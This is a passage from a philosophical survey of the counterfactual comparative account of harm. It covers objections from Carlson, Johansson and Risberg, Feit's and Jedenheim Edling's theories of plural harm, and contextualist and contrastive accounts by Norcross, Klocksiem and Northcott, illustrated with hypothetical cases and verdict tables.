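and a negative value is a benefit. For two options a and b,

h(a) − h(b) = [W(b) − W(a)] + [W(not-a) − W(not-b)].

If both options have the same baseline, the second bracket is 0, and the option with the lower h leaves the person better off. If the baselines differ, it may not. Suppose that if Knight had left Phil alone, the nearest alternative would have been choking him. Leaving Phil alone then benefits him by 10 (100 against 90), while choking him benefits him by 60 (90 against 30). If Knight chose whatever benefits Phil most, in CCA's sense, he would choke Phil.

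Carlson's main example concerns a person's own interests. You can throw a dart at either of two boards, and you can hit whichever you choose. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting a thin ring around it wins $1,200, but you can't hit the ring at will. Hitting board 2 wins $100, and missing everything wins nothing. If you hit board 1, the nearest way of not hitting it is to land in the ring, while if you hit board 2, the nearest way of not hitting it is to miss. In another case, a machine picks one of two coins and tosses it. Coin 1 wins you $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails, while coin 2 loses you $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails. If either coin lands tails, it would otherwise have landed heads.

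| Event | Result | Result otherwise | CCA's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit board 1 | +$1,000 | +$1,200 | Harm |
| Hit board 2 | +$100 | $0 | Benefit |
| Coin 1 lands tails | +$1,000 | +$2,000 | Harm |
| Coin 2 lands tails | −$1,000 | −$2,000 | Benefit |

Carlson considers it a platitude that if one option would benefit you and another would not, you have some reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to choose the one that would. This principle and CCA together imply that you have a reason to aim for $100 instead of $1,000. Carlson says he cannot think of any reason to do so. The coins raise the same problem for what we have reason to prefer, because nobody has a reason to hope to lose $1,000 rather than gain $1,000.

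A defender might deny that you would have hit the ring and say only that you might have. Carlson answers that hitting board 1 would then neither harm nor benefit you, but hitting board 2 would still benefit you, so the principle still fails. The coin example is harder to dispute, because it is natural to say that a coin that landed tails would otherwise have landed heads.

Feit responds in a 2019 article by giving harm a more limited role in moral theory. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) calls this the most elaborate defence of its kind and argues that it fails. The limited role has some appeal, because nobody needs the concept of harm to know which board to aim at. But Mill's principle and the Hippocratic injunction both use that concept to guide action. If CCA defines harm correctly, and harm gives us so little guidance, those principles need restating in other terms.

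### Can a harm be much better for you than a benefit?

In 2021, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg turned the problem into a test. If one option would leave you much better off than another, the better one cannot be a harm while the worse one is a benefit. This principle seems hard to deny, and it does not concern reasons, so giving harm a smaller role in moral theory does not avoid the test.

Their counterexample to CCA concerns Beth, who can visit a fantastic resort, a moderately nice one or a terrible one, or can voluntarily go to prison for life. If she had not gone to the nice resort, she would have gone to the fantastic one. She would go to the terrible resort only if she had lost her preference for pleasurable experiences, in which case she might as well have gone to prison. CCA therefore implies that the nice resort would harm her and the terrible one would benefit her.

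One of Feit's two replies in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022) was that the example relies on backtracking, since Beth's preferences would have to differ before she chose the terrible resort. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg answered in 2024 that some backtracking is unavoidable. If we always hold a person's preferences fixed, almost anyone who had chosen differently would have acted against her own preferences. If we also hold her intentions and decisions fixed, most of the things she could have done would have been slips. This seems right, but making Beth indifferent to pleasure is a big change for the sake of one holiday. She might more easily have picked the terrible resort by misreading a brochure, and then the nearest alternative could well be the fantastic one.

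Another example involves no change in preferences. Carlson had already used it in *Reply to Klocksiem on the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2020), in a separate exchange about CCA and reasons. You can press one of four buttons. The first is very good for you, the second slightly less good, the third very bad, and the fourth even worse. If you press the second, you would otherwise have pressed the first, and if you press the third, you would otherwise have pressed the fourth. On CCA, pressing the second button would harm you and pressing the third would benefit you.

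Feit's other reply is that the test itself is wrong. He would replace it with a weaker one that allows the much better option to be a harm as long as the worse option would either harm you or be one of a group of events that together harm you. He thinks the original test seems plausible only because we overlook joint harm.

Carlson and colleagues answer that the weaker test gives no reason to drop the original, because anything that passes the original also passes the weaker one. They also doubt that the groups Feit needs will always exist. Suppose you press one of the first two buttons because they are on the left and you prefer using your left hand. Without that preference you would have pressed a bad button, so the preference benefits you by itself. Feit's theory excludes superfluous events from a group, so the preference and pressing the second button do not form a beneficial group.

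Even where suitable groups exist, they may be irrelevant to the problem. Carlson and colleagues imagine that you are whistling as you press the second button, and that you would have been killed if you had neither whistled nor pressed it. Pressing the button then belongs to a group of events that benefits you, but this doesn't explain how pressing it could be a harm when pressing the third button would be a benefit. The odd verdict comes from the shifting baseline, as it did with the darts.

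### Intentions, risk and rights

If neither assassin harms the victim, something else must explain why each acts wrongly, and their intentions are an obvious candidate. *Overdetermination and Obligation* discusses acts that make no difference to a bad outcome but belong to a group of acts that does. It rejects Parfit's view that the wrongness of such an act depends directly on what the group brings about, and argues that the agent's intentions determine whether the act is wrong. It also argues that intentions affect whether someone is liable to punishment, to paying compensation and to defensive force. This fits the assassins, who each intend to kill, but it fits less well when nobody intends any damage. Suppose that Ana and Ben, who do maintenance, each carelessly leave both interlocks on the press switched off. Neither intends anything bad, but the worker has still lost the use of her hand,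 and it still seems that Ana, Ben or both harmed her.

Risk better explains what is wrong with carelessness. Suppose the first assassin thinks there is a 10% chance that someone else will fire. If he holds his fire, the victim's expected loss is 6 (a tenth of 60), and if he fires it is 60, so firing adds 54. That gives him a strong reason not to fire, whatever the other assassin actually does. But the added risk falls to zero as he becomes certain of the second shot, and few people would think that makes it acceptable to shoot. The added risk is also the same for an equally dangerous assassin who misses.

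The victim still has a right that the first assassin not shoot him, even though the second assassin is present. Phil likewise has a right that Knight not choke him. Someone who accepts CCA's verdicts can therefore say that Knight wrongs Phil without harming him, and blame Knight just as severely. Compensation is harder to explain. If Knight owes Phil for his medical bills and the loss of his voice, the amount seems to depend on the damage, but according to CCA, Knight has left Phil better off. Rights also can't explain why Batman's heart attack seems harmful to most writers, since it violates nobody's rights.

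Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, suggests another explanation, which ties the wrongness to what actually happened. In Parfit's cases, each act belongs to the group because it is causally related to a particular harmful event, even though it adds nothing to the total damage. That relation might make the act wrong. This explanation fits well with CCA, which counts the victim's death as a harm to him, since each assassin would then act wrongly because of how his shot is connected to that death. But it requires a view of causation on which a shot can cause a death that would have happened anyway, and Lewis declined to say whether either of two simultaneous shots causes the death.

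## Harm done by several events together

Parfit holds that in the assassins' case X and Y together harm the victim, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. In 2015 Feit developed this idea into a theory of plural harm, which keeps CCA for single events and adds that several events can harm a person together. On this theory, neither shot harms the victim by itself, but the two shots together do.

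Feit calls the two shots a "plurality" of events. The word refers to the shots together, not to a set or a bigger event with the shots as its parts. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg compare this to pearls that together form a circle although no single pearl does. A plurality, or group, may have only one member, so the same definition can cover one event or many.

Let W be the person's actual well-being, and let W(−E) be what it would have been if none of the events in group E had occurred. The plainest condition for joint harm is then:

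- E harms the person if and only if W(−E) > W.

When E is a single event, this is just CCA. When E is the two shots, W(−E) is 100 and W is 40, so the shots together harm the victim by 60.

### Keeping the blackbird out

Suppose that a blackbird sings while the assassins fire. If neither shot had occurred and the bird had been silent, the victim would have lived, so the plain condition implies that the two shots and the birdsong together harm him. Parfit noticed this problem, using the example of Fred Astaire dancing nearby. He answered that the group who together harm someone is the smallest group such that, if all its members had acted differently, the harm would not have happened. Feit applied the same restriction to events.

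Sometimes, however, no single group is the smallest. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling 2021) adapts a case of Norcross's in which a hundred miners die if two or more people stand on a platform. X, Y and Z are standing on it. The miners would have lived if any two of the three had stayed off, so three groups of two tie for smallest. Read strictly, Parfit's restriction to the smallest group implies that no group of these people harms the miners, although he introduced joint harm to avoid results like this.

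The remedy is to compare a group only with the smaller groups inside it. On the minimal plurality account, a group E harms a person if and only if:

- W(−E) > W, and
- no smaller group F within E is such that W(−F) > W.

A group that meets both conditions can be called a minimal harm. Formal definitions of actual causation contain a similar clause, for much the same reason. The two shots and the birdsong are not a minimal harm, because the two shots alone make the difference. On the platform, each pair of people is a minimal harm to the miners.

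The account also handles an objection by Brian Talbot to views like Parfit's. Two machines and a man called Barry all shoot Abel. The first machine's shot was enough to kill him, while the second machine's shot and Barry's would have killed him only together. Talbot points out that Barry doesn't belong to the smallest group needed to kill Abel, which is the first machine alone. But if neither Barry's shot nor the first machine's had been fired, Abel would have survived the second machine's shot. If only one of them had been missing, he would still have died. So these two shots form a minimal harm, and Jedenheim Edling concludes that Talbot's case doesn't undermine this kind of account.

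### Putting minimal harms together

In Three Shooters, X, Y and U fire at the same moment, and it takes two bullets to kill the victim. One bullet would not even have injured him. The minimal plurality account implies that each pair of shots harms him but that the three shots together do not, because he would have been uninjured without any one of the pairs. Feit wants to say that the three shots together harm him too. This is not obviously right, since two shots were enough to kill him, and the three critics find the minimal account's answer plausible here.

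A stronger reason to go beyond the minimal account comes from their own case, Deadly Mixture. X and Y each inject Z with a different substance. Neither substance is toxic by itself, but the mixture kills him, so D = X × Y, the same equation as for the press when Ana and Ben each disable one interlock. Z would have lived if either injection had not occurred, so each injection is a minimal harm on its own. The pair is therefore not minimal, and the account implies that the two injections do not harm Z together. Yet this looks like the clearest example of people harming someone together, since neither substance would have done anything without the other.

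Jedenheim Edling suggests a defence, using a parallel case in which someone dies only if two buttons are both pressed. We may think that the two acts together harm the victim only because we confuse the group with its members, each of which harms him. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg answer this defence in *Plural harm*. If a mosquito bites Z and someone insults him, each event harms him, but the two events are unrelated. Saying that each injection harms Z treats the injections like the bite and the insult, and leaves out the fact that the injections killed him together.

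Feit's general account gives the answer most people expect. A group of events harms a person if it is a minimal harm or consists entirely of minimal harms. In Three Shooters, the three shots consist of pairs that are minimal harms, so the three together harm the victim. In Deadly Mixture, each injection is a minimal harm, so the two together are also a harm. The blackbird's song is still excluded because it belongs to no minimal harm.

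However, this account also implies that any two harms to the same person together make up a third harm. If Jedenheim Edling closed a door on his finger as a child and got a parking ticket as an adult, the two events together harm him. That is odd, though perhaps only in the way that it is odd to mention the two events together. Feit thinks a complete theory would define harm at a particular time, so that events this far apart would not be combined into one harm.

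### Harmful and beneficial at once

The side effect does more damage when the harms interact. In Painkillers, Z has a terrible headache and takes two pills, A and B. They cure the headache but give him heartburn. Either pill would have cured the headache without causing heartburn, and he would have taken each even if he had not taken the other. If the headache costs 30 and the heartburn 10, then with A and B equal to 1 when he takes the pills:

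W = 100 − 30 × (1 − A) × (1 − B) − 10 × A × B

| Pills taken | W |
|---|---|
| Both, as things were | 90 |
| Only one | 100 |
| Neither | 70 |

Z would have been 10 better off without pill A, and the same is true of pill B. Each pill is a minimal harm, so the general account implies that the two together harm him, even though he would have been 20 worse off with neither.

The verdict that the two pills together harm Z may be acceptable, since taking one pill would have been better still. But Feit, like most defenders of CCA, treats benefit as the mirror image of harm, so joint benefit is defined like joint harm, with "worse off" in place of "better off". Z would have been worse off taking neither pill, but not worse off taking just one, so the pair is also a minimal benefit. The general account therefore implies that taking the two pills both harms Z overall and benefits him overall, which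 can't be true. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg consider this fatal to the account.

Feit prefers a quantified version that allows for degrees of harm. A group of events is a minimal harm of size n if the person would have been better off by n had none of the events occurred, and this is not true of any smaller group within it. A group harms the person by n if it is a minimal harm of size n or consists entirely of minimal harms that are each of size n.

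Torturers, a case that Jedenheim Edling discusses, illustrates the advantage. X and Y each press a button, and the victim feels 100 units of pain. X's button alone would have caused all 100, and Y's alone would have caused 75. Without X's act the victim would have been 25 better off, so on the general account X's act is a harm and Y's belongs to no harmful group. On the quantified version, X's act alone is a harm of 25, and the two acts together are a harm of 100, because the victim would have avoided all the pain only if neither had acted. This seems a better description of what the two did.

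But quantifying harm does not solve Painkillers. Each pill is a harm of size 10, so the two together are a harm of size 10, and they are also a benefit of size 20. If one pill had been a harm of size 11 instead, the pair would not have counted as a harm. The critics find it arbitrary that two harms of equal size should together make a third harm when two of slightly different sizes need not. Defining harm at a time doesn't help either, because we can suppose that both pills would have made the same difference at the same moment.

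If Feit denied that benefit is the mirror image of harm, he would have to explain why CCA is right about harm but wrong about benefit, when the two halves of the account seem equally plausible. He could not move far from the mirror image anyway. If CCA is true of harm and nothing can be both a harm and a benefit, then an event that leaves someone worse off cannot benefit her, so the definition of benefit must be much like CCA's. The critics also point out that changing the definition of benefit wouldn't remove the underlying oddity. However benefit is defined, we can call the mirror image of harm "anti-harm", and the account would still imply that two pills can together be both a harm and an anti-harm, although no single event can be both.

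*Plural harm* credits an anonymous reviewer with a more promising repair, which adds the plain condition to the general account. A group that consists of minimal harms is then a harm only if W(−E) > W. Since W(−E) can't be both higher and lower than W, no group can be both harmful and beneficial. The two painkillers count as a benefit, and the verdicts on Three Shooters and Deadly Mixture stay the same.

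Against this version, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg offer Three Injectors. Z is dying from a snake bite, and three people independently inject him with an antidote. One dose would cure him, but two or more kill him, so Z dies. Each pair of injections is a minimal harm, because if that pair had not been given, he would have received just one dose and survived. But if none of the three had been given, the snake bite would have killed him. The repaired version therefore implies that the three injections together don't harm him, while the three shots in Three Shooters together do harm their victim. The critics find it very implausible to treat the two cases differently.

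The snake bite is a real difference between them, but Feit can't comfortably appeal to it. The bite would have killed Z if nobody had injected him, so it is a backup cause, and the theory of plural harm is meant to stop backup causes from hiding harms. But the repaired version still implies that each pair of injections harms Z, so it accounts for his death. This problem seems much less serious than implying that the same two pills harm and benefit the same man.

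The reviewer also suggested that taking both pills harms Z while taking at least one benefits him. But taking at least one pill isn't a particular event, and if things of that sort can do harm, we don't need a theory of plural harm to explain Two Shooters. We could say that being shot by at least one of the two men harms the victim.

### Events that depend on each other

The second poisoning case in Parfit's pair raises a different difficulty. Y kills the victim only because X has poisoned him, so Y would not have killed him if X had not acted. X's act is therefore a harm by itself, and Y's act belongs to no minimal harm.

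Norcross has a similar case, which Jedenheim Edling calls Poisoner and Shooter. X tricks Norcross into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Because the poison tastes bitter, Norcross goes to a soda machine, where Y, who is practising to be an assassin, shoots him painlessly. Had Norcross not drunk the poison, he would not have gone to the machine, and Y would have given up waiting and become an accountant. Feit's general account implies that X harms Norcross and that Y's shot isn't even one of the events that together harm him.

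One could reply that Norcross was as good as dead when Y fired. To test this, Jedenheim Edling supposes instead that Norcross was thirsty and would have gone to the machine anyway. He is just as close to death when Y shoots him, but now neither act depends on the other, and the general account implies that X's trick and Y's shot harm him together. It is hard to see why Y's shot should be excluded from the events that together harm Norcross merely because X's crime gave Y the opportunity to kill him.

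Feit discussed this difficulty using another of Norcross's cases. X tells a joke so funny that Norcross laughs himself hoarse and goes to buy a Coke, which a canning accident has poisoned. Y shoots him before he can drink it. Feit thought his account left Y's shot out of every harmful group. He defended this by imagining that a freak electrical discharge had killed Norcross instead, arguing that we would be less inclined to think the discharge harmed him, since it spared him a painful death.

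Jedenheim Edling finds two mistakes in this. First, the discharge may well benefit Norcross, but an act can benefit someone and still belong to a group that harms him. Suppose two people each press a button and cause a man horrible pain. If only one of them had pressed, his pain would have been far worse, and if neither had, he would have felt nothing. On CCA each of them benefits him, although together they have caused him horrible pain for no reason. Second, Feit's account doesn't have the implication he was defending. Norcross's buying the Coke and Y's shot form a minimal harm, since he would have survived if neither had happened and died if either had. That solution isn't available in Poisoner and Shooter, where Norcross has already swallowed the poison when he buys the drink.

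Jedenheim Edling's own account drops the requirement that no smaller group makes the difference. Instead, he requires that each event in the group would have left the person no better off if it had occurred without the others. Groups that meet this requirement and the plain condition are the basic harms. As in Feit's general account, any group made up of basic harms is also a harm.

Here is the calculation for Poisoner and Shooter, with the same illustrative figures as for Parfit's poisonings:

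| | W |
|---|---|
| X poisons him and Y shoots him, as things were | 40 |
| Neither occurs | 100 |
| X poisons him but Y does not shoot | 30 |
| Y shoots him but X does not poison him | 40 |

Norcross would have been better off if neither act had occurred, but no better off if only one had, so the two acts harm him together. In a causal model, the last row uses do(X = 0, Y = 1), which keeps Y's act in place instead of letting it disappear along with X's. The blackbird's song is still excluded, because the victim in Two Shooters would have been much better off if the bird had sung and nobody had fired.

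This ability to separate events that normally go together can also produce odd results. Suppose that X poisons a man and Y gives him an antidote, which Y would not have done if X hadn't poisoned him. The antidote saves him after some suffering, but it would have killed him if he hadn't been poisoned. The man would have been better off if neither event had happened, but no better off if only one had, so the account implies that the poisoning and the antidote together harm him. Jedenheim Edling thinks this seems odd only because we imagine that Y means well. He asks us to suppose instead that Y believes the man hasn't been poisoned and is trying to kill him. This may make the result seem less odd, but the antidote saves the man's life in both cases.

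Carlson, Johansson and Risberg give an example that is worse for the account. X shoots Z dead, someone freezes the body to −30 degrees, and Y later warms it to −29. In the closest world where Y warms the corpse although X did not shoot, something else must have killed Z. He is therefore no better off there, and the account implies that X's shot and Y's warming of the corpse together harm him. Setting the variables by hand, as in a causal model, would avoid this result because Z would be alive, but it would then be unclear what Y was warming.

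Jedenheim Edling's account does not rescue Feit's reply about the four buttons either. That reply requires your pressing the second button to belong to a group of events that benefits you. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg suppose that if you had pressed it without your left-hand preference, you would have used your right hand, less comfortably. You would then have been worse off, so the pressing and the preference don't form a basic benefit on Jedenheim Edling's account.

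### The dismemberment that never happens

In Two Shooters and the case of Batman's heart attack, a second event completes the harmful group. In Bobby Knight's case there is no such event, because the dismemberment never happens and so cannot be one of the events that harm Phil. Feit calls this the problem of unavailable events.

Feit's answer starts from the claim that Knight would have dismembered Phil if he had not choked him. Feit holds that something about the actual world must make a claim like this true, and here he thinks it is certain mental states of Knight's, perhaps feelings of rage. So the group that harms Phil consists of the choking and those mental states. If none of them had occurred, Phil would have been unhurt.

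Johansson and Risberg object that rage does not make the claim true, at least if making something true means guaranteeing it. Knight could have been in exactly the same rage while Phil was an expert at escaping dismemberment. Adding more actual events to the group wouldn't help, because they could all have occurred alongside a demon determined to stop anyone from dismembering Phil. Feit could reply that the demon's absence is an event. But then Batman's not giving Robin the golf clubs would be an event too, and Feit's defence of CCA against the omission problem relies on denying that such things are events.

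This objection sets a demanding standard that Feit may not need to meet. The plain condition only requires that Phil would have been better off if neither the choking nor the rage had occurred. The rage doesn't have to lead to a dismemberment in every possible world, only in the closest one.

The more damaging objection concerns the minimality condition. Suppose that Knight would not have touched Phil without the rage. In the model used earlier, removing the rage then raises W from 90 to 100, so the rage is a minimal harm by itself and the choking is surplus, like the birdsong. Now suppose instead that the rage accounts only for Knight's readiness to dismember Phil, and that other hostile feelings made him attack Phil at all. Without the choking and the rage, those feelings would probably have led Knight to hurt Phil just as badly in some other way, so removing both makes Phil no better off.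 If we add the other feelings to the group, the choking is surplus again, because removing those feelings alone makes Phil better off. Either way, Feit's theory implies that the choking neither harms Phil nor belongs to any group of events that does.

Jedenheim Edling's account avoids this. In the simpler version, Phil's well-being is 100 without the choking and the rage, 90 if Knight chokes him without being in a rage, and 30 if Knight is in a rage but does not choke him. His actual well-being is 90. He would have been no better off if only one of the two events had occurred, but better off if neither had, so the choking and the rage together harm him. In the other version, the events that together harm him are the choking and both sets of feelings. The solution requires us to consider Knight choking Phil calmly and for no reason, which is far from anything that could have happened that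 day. That seems less troubling than warming the corpse of a living man, since people occasionally choke others in cold blood.

The table gives each account's verdict on the whole group of events in each case. "Neither" means that the group is neither a harm nor a benefit, though individual events or smaller groups within it may be harms or benefits.

| Group of events | Plain condition | Minimal | General | Quantified | General, repaired | Jedenheim Edling |
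|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Shooters: both shots | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| The same, with the blackbird | Harm | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Three Shooters: all three shots | Harm | Neither | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Painkillers: both pills | Benefit | Benefit | Harm and benefit | Harm and benefit | Benefit | Harm and benefit |
| Deadly Mixture: both injections | Harm | Neither | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
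| Late Shooter: both shots | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Three Injectors: all three injections | Neither | Neither | Harm | Harm | Neither | Harm |
| Torturers: both buttons | Harm | Neither | Neither | Harm | Neither | Neither |
| Poisoner and Shooter: both acts | Harm | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Harm |
| Bobby Knight: rage and choking | Harm | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Harm |

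The plain condition does surprisingly well. It obviously fails in the blackbird case, but each attempt to exclude the blackbird has lost something else that the condition gets right. Requiring that W(−E) > W, which repairs Feit's general account, would also repair Jedenheim Edling's. It would change his verdict on the painkillers to a benefit without affecting the rows for Norcross and Knight. It would not fix the corpse or antidote cases, because the victim really would have been better off if none of the events had occurred.

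### Is belonging to a harmful group enough?

All of these accounts imply CCA, so none of them implies that either assassin harms the victim by himself. Feit thinks this is tolerable as long as something harms the victim and the shot is part of it. He says of Knight that it would be embarrassing to imply that no harm has occurred at all.

Plural harm avoids that consequence in some cases where CCA cannot. In an example of Johansson and Risberg's, someone makes you painfully ill while forcing you to take a medicine that cures the illness but leaves you disabled. Either act without the other would have been even worse for you, and if the agent had not done both, he would still have done one of them. On CCA, each act benefits you, and so does the combined action. Without joint harm, we would have to say that the agent disabled you but only benefited you. Feit's theory implies that the two acts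 together harm you, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if neither act had occurred. It is a little strange that the two acts harm you while the single action they make up benefits you. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, thinks the difference-making idea behind CCA counts against joint harm here as well, because if the two acts had not both occurred, one of them still would have.

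The case for treating membership in a harmful group as close to harming is weakest in Late Shooter. X shoots Z dead, and Y then fires into the body. If X had not fired, Y would still have fired and would have killed Z. Every account in the table implies that the two shots harm Z together but that neither harms him on its own, so the shots have the same status even though only X's killed him. If Y's shot can belong to a harmful group without affecting Z at all, then belonging to such a group is very different from harming someone, as the critics argue in *Plural harm*.

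Batman's heart attack and the cannonball likewise harm him together, and both belong equally to the harmful group. This improves on CCA's verdict. But Bradley complained that the cannonball doesn't seem relevant to whether the heart attack was harmful, and the theory of plural harm makes the cannonball indispensable. Without it there would be no group, and the heart attack would harm Batman by itself.

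In *Bad Things*, Feit gives a more detailed account of plural harm, including its size and when the victim suffers it. According to the abstract in the University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*, he also argues that our reasons against harming others as such are fairly weak, and become strong only when the others have a legitimate interest in how we behave. The victim of the two assassins has a legitimate interest in neither of them shooting him. If that interest is what makes each shot wrong, it matters less that neither shot is a harm by itself.

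This may satisfactorily explain why the assassins should not fire, but it is less useful to a court deciding whether X or Y owes compensation to Z's family in Late Shooter. The amount is easy to set, because the group's harm is 60. But membership in the group gives the court no reason to make X pay rather than Y. The fact that would settle the matter is that X's bullet killed Z and Y's did not, and none of the accounts in the table uses that fact.

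## Changing what the outcome is compared with

Feit's theory of plural harm imagines away a larger group of events. Other philosophers keep to a single act and change what they compare it with. Their accounts all fit one formula:

h(a) = W(baseline) − W(a)

W(baseline) is the person's well-being in the situation an account uses for comparison. On CCA, that situation is what would have happened without the act, so choking Phil is a benefit of 60. If the baseline is instead leaving Phil alone, where his well-being is 100, the choking is a harm of 10. Keeping the golf clubs is a harm of 10 if the baseline is giving them to Robin, and no harm if the baseline is Batman doing nothing.

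In Two Shooters, the victim's W is 40 whatever the first assassin does, unless he can stop the second shot. Any account that compares his shot only with other things he might have done therefore gives a difference of 40 − 40 = 0. For the shot to count as a harm, the baseline must also change what someone else does.

### Any better alternative

Knight's case troubled Johansson and Risberg because he could have left Phil alone. Under the simplest rule that accounts for this, a free act harms someone if and only if the agent could have done something else that would have left that person better off. The baseline is then the available act that is best for that person. Choking Phil is a harm of at least 10, whatever Knight would otherwise have done in his rage.

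Under this rule, keeping the golf clubs is also a harm, but so is almost everything else Batman does. An act is not a harm only if nothing else the agent could have done would have been better for the person. As Johansson and Risberg point out, the best thing you could do for someone usually involves an extreme sacrifice, such as giving her everything you own or travelling a long way to become her servant for life. At almost any moment you could do this for any one of a huge number of people, and any of them could do it for you. The rule therefore implies that you are harming all of them and that they are all harming you.

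If harm is measured against the best outcome a person could have had, even generous people harm others. Suppose a woman has £1,000 and could send it to any of a thousand strangers. If she sends it all to one of them, she harms the other 999 by £1,000 each. If she divides it equally, each stranger gets £1 instead of £1,000, so she harms all of them by £999 each. Either way the losses add up to £999,000, although she never had more than £1,000. She could not follow a principle that forbids harm, because every choice she has harms somebody.

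CCA avoids this because it compares her act only with what she would have done otherwise. If she had not paid her rent with the money, she would not have sent it to a stranger. The difficulty is to find a baseline that depends partly on what Knight could have done without depending on everything Batman could have done.

### Letting the conversation choose

On Norcross's contextualist account, an act harms someone if and only if she is worse off than she would have been if the agent had performed "the appropriate alternative". The context in which we are speaking determines which alternative is appropriate by making some more salient than others. If Phil's friends are discussing how a coach ought to treat visitors, the appropriate alternative is presumably leaving Phil alone, and it is true to say that Knight harmed him. If Knight's therapist is reviewing his progress, the appropriate alternative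 may be dismembering Phil, and it is true to say that Knight benefited him. The verdict on the golf clubs also varies with context, but the verdict on each assassin in Two Shooters does not, because nothing he could have done instead would have saved the victim.

Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, keeps CCA's wording but makes the counterfactual depend on context. He holds that there may be no single way things would have gone otherwise, and that the features of a case that interest us determine which possible world we compare with the actual one. In his example, someone breaks your legs. This harms you compared with a world where everyone leaves you alone, but not compared with a world where another man, who is determined to kill you unless he finds you injured, carries out his plan. The comparison world can differ from the actual one in what several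 people do, so Klocksiem can say that each assassin in Two Shooters harms the victim if we compare with a world where nobody shoots.

He treats omissions by asking how far away the better world is. As Hanna quotes him, we tend to call something a harm if the world in which the person is better off was very close and it took an intervention to prevent it. We tend to call it a mere failure to benefit if that world was distant and it would have taken an intervention to bring it about. On this account, buying the clubs for Robin matters because it brings the better world closer. Klocksiem has since offered another answer to the omission problem, which distinguishes a harm's occurring from an agent's doing harm. On this view, Robin might suffer a harm that Batman has not done to him. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for that distinction.

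The Knight case is a problem for both versions of contextualism. Telling the story requires mentioning that Knight would otherwise have dismembered Phil, which makes the dismemberment as salient as it could be. Yet hearers still think that Knight harmed Phil. Immerman takes this to refute Klocksiem and to leave Norcross with a dilemma. If dismemberment is the appropriate alternative, Norcross's account gives the wrong verdict. If it is not, Norcross has to explain why, and he deliberately gives no detailed account of how context determines the appropriate alternative.

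Contextualism also weakens the concept of harm. Suppose Phil sues, and his lawyer says that Knight harmed him while Knight's lawyer denies it. If the lawyers have different alternatives in mind, they may both be speaking truly, and the court must choose between the alternatives on some other ground before it can decide the question. Norcross accepts consequences of this kind. He says that harm and benefit lack "the kind of metaphysical grounding required to play fundamental roles in ethical theory", and that judgements about them add nothing distinctive to our reasons for acting.

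Eggleston defends the opposite view, that some acts really harm people. Norcross describes their disagreement as being about whether "harm" contains an indexical element, as "here" does, or works more like "Colorado", which refers to the same place whoever is speaking. Eggleston objects that on Norcross's account a speaker can't be confident that an act harmed someone without knowing what the appropriate alternative is. Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that Eggleston's speaker also needs to know what would have happened if the agent had been inactive, or absent from the scene. This is a fair answer to the objection about knowledge, but the two lawyers would still be talking past each other.

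### Naming the alternative

The lawyers would no longer talk past each other if each of them named the alternative. On a contrastive account, an act harms someone only relative to some other act or event, so "Knight harmed Phil" is incomplete in the way that "Leeds is north" is incomplete. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, derives such an account from a contrastive theory of causation. Let c be the cause, e its effect on the person, and c* and e* the alternatives to them. Then someone suffers a harm just in case:

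- c rather than c* causes e rather than e*, and
- e leaves her worse off than e* would have done.

Northcott takes the first condition to mean that if c* had happened, e* would have happened. Whether something counts as harm depends on what the cause is contrasted with, as well as what the effect is contrasted with. Sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it did Socrates no harm, but sipping hemlock rather than wine did. Thomas Bontly also defends a causal and contrastive account of harm, but he uses it to deal with acts on which a future person's existence depends.

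The three cases come out as follows:

- Choking Phil rather than leaving him alone is a harm of 10, and choking him rather than dismembering him is a benefit of 60.
- Keeping the clubs rather than giving them to Robin is a harm of 10, and keeping them rather than throwing them in a lake is neither a harm nor a benefit.
- Firing at the victim rather than holding fire does no harm in Two Shooters, because the other bullet still kills him.

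In Two Shooters, each shot counts as a harm only if the contrast is that neither man fires. But if a contrast can include changes to what other people do, the blackbird's singing also harms the victim, relative to a world where it is silent and nobody shoots.

A fixed contrast solves Carlson's problem with the darts. The harm of a rather than b is W(b) − W(a), so the baseline can't shift between the two options. Hitting the $100 board rather than the $1,000 board is a harm of $900, and hitting the $1,000 board rather than the $100 board is a benefit of the same size, whereas CCA had the harm and the benefit the wrong way round.

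Northcott also applies contrasts to omissions. In his example, he leaves town and entrusts his plants to a friend, who doesn't water them, and they die. The Queen of England didn't water them either, and they would have lived if she had, so it is hard to distinguish her omission from the friend's on a simple counterfactual account. Northcott answers that the salient contrast is the friend watering the plants, not the Queen watering them. He draws on research showing that people pick out as causes whatever is statistically rare, morally notable or dysfunctional, and argues that the same norms affect judgements of harm.

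He claims less for preemption, where he thinks that our judgements are unreliable. He compares three cases:

- A fielder catches a baseball that was travelling in the direction of the moon. Without the catch, it would soon have fallen to the ground. People deny that he prevented it from harming the astronauts there.
- A departing hotel guest hands back a drinks coupon, which the receptionist gives to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons. People deny that returning the coupon harmed the new guest.
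- A loan shark breaks a man's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do the same. People agree that the loan shark harms him.

Northcott says all three cases have the same structure, so the difference in our reactions may come from how the story is framed. In that case it would be premature to reject counterfactual accounts because of preemption. But the cases differ in a way that could matter. The loan shark breaks the man's legs himself, while the departing guest only returns one coupon to a large supply, and someone else hands it over. If harming someone involves doing the damage, our reactions to the two cases are consistent.

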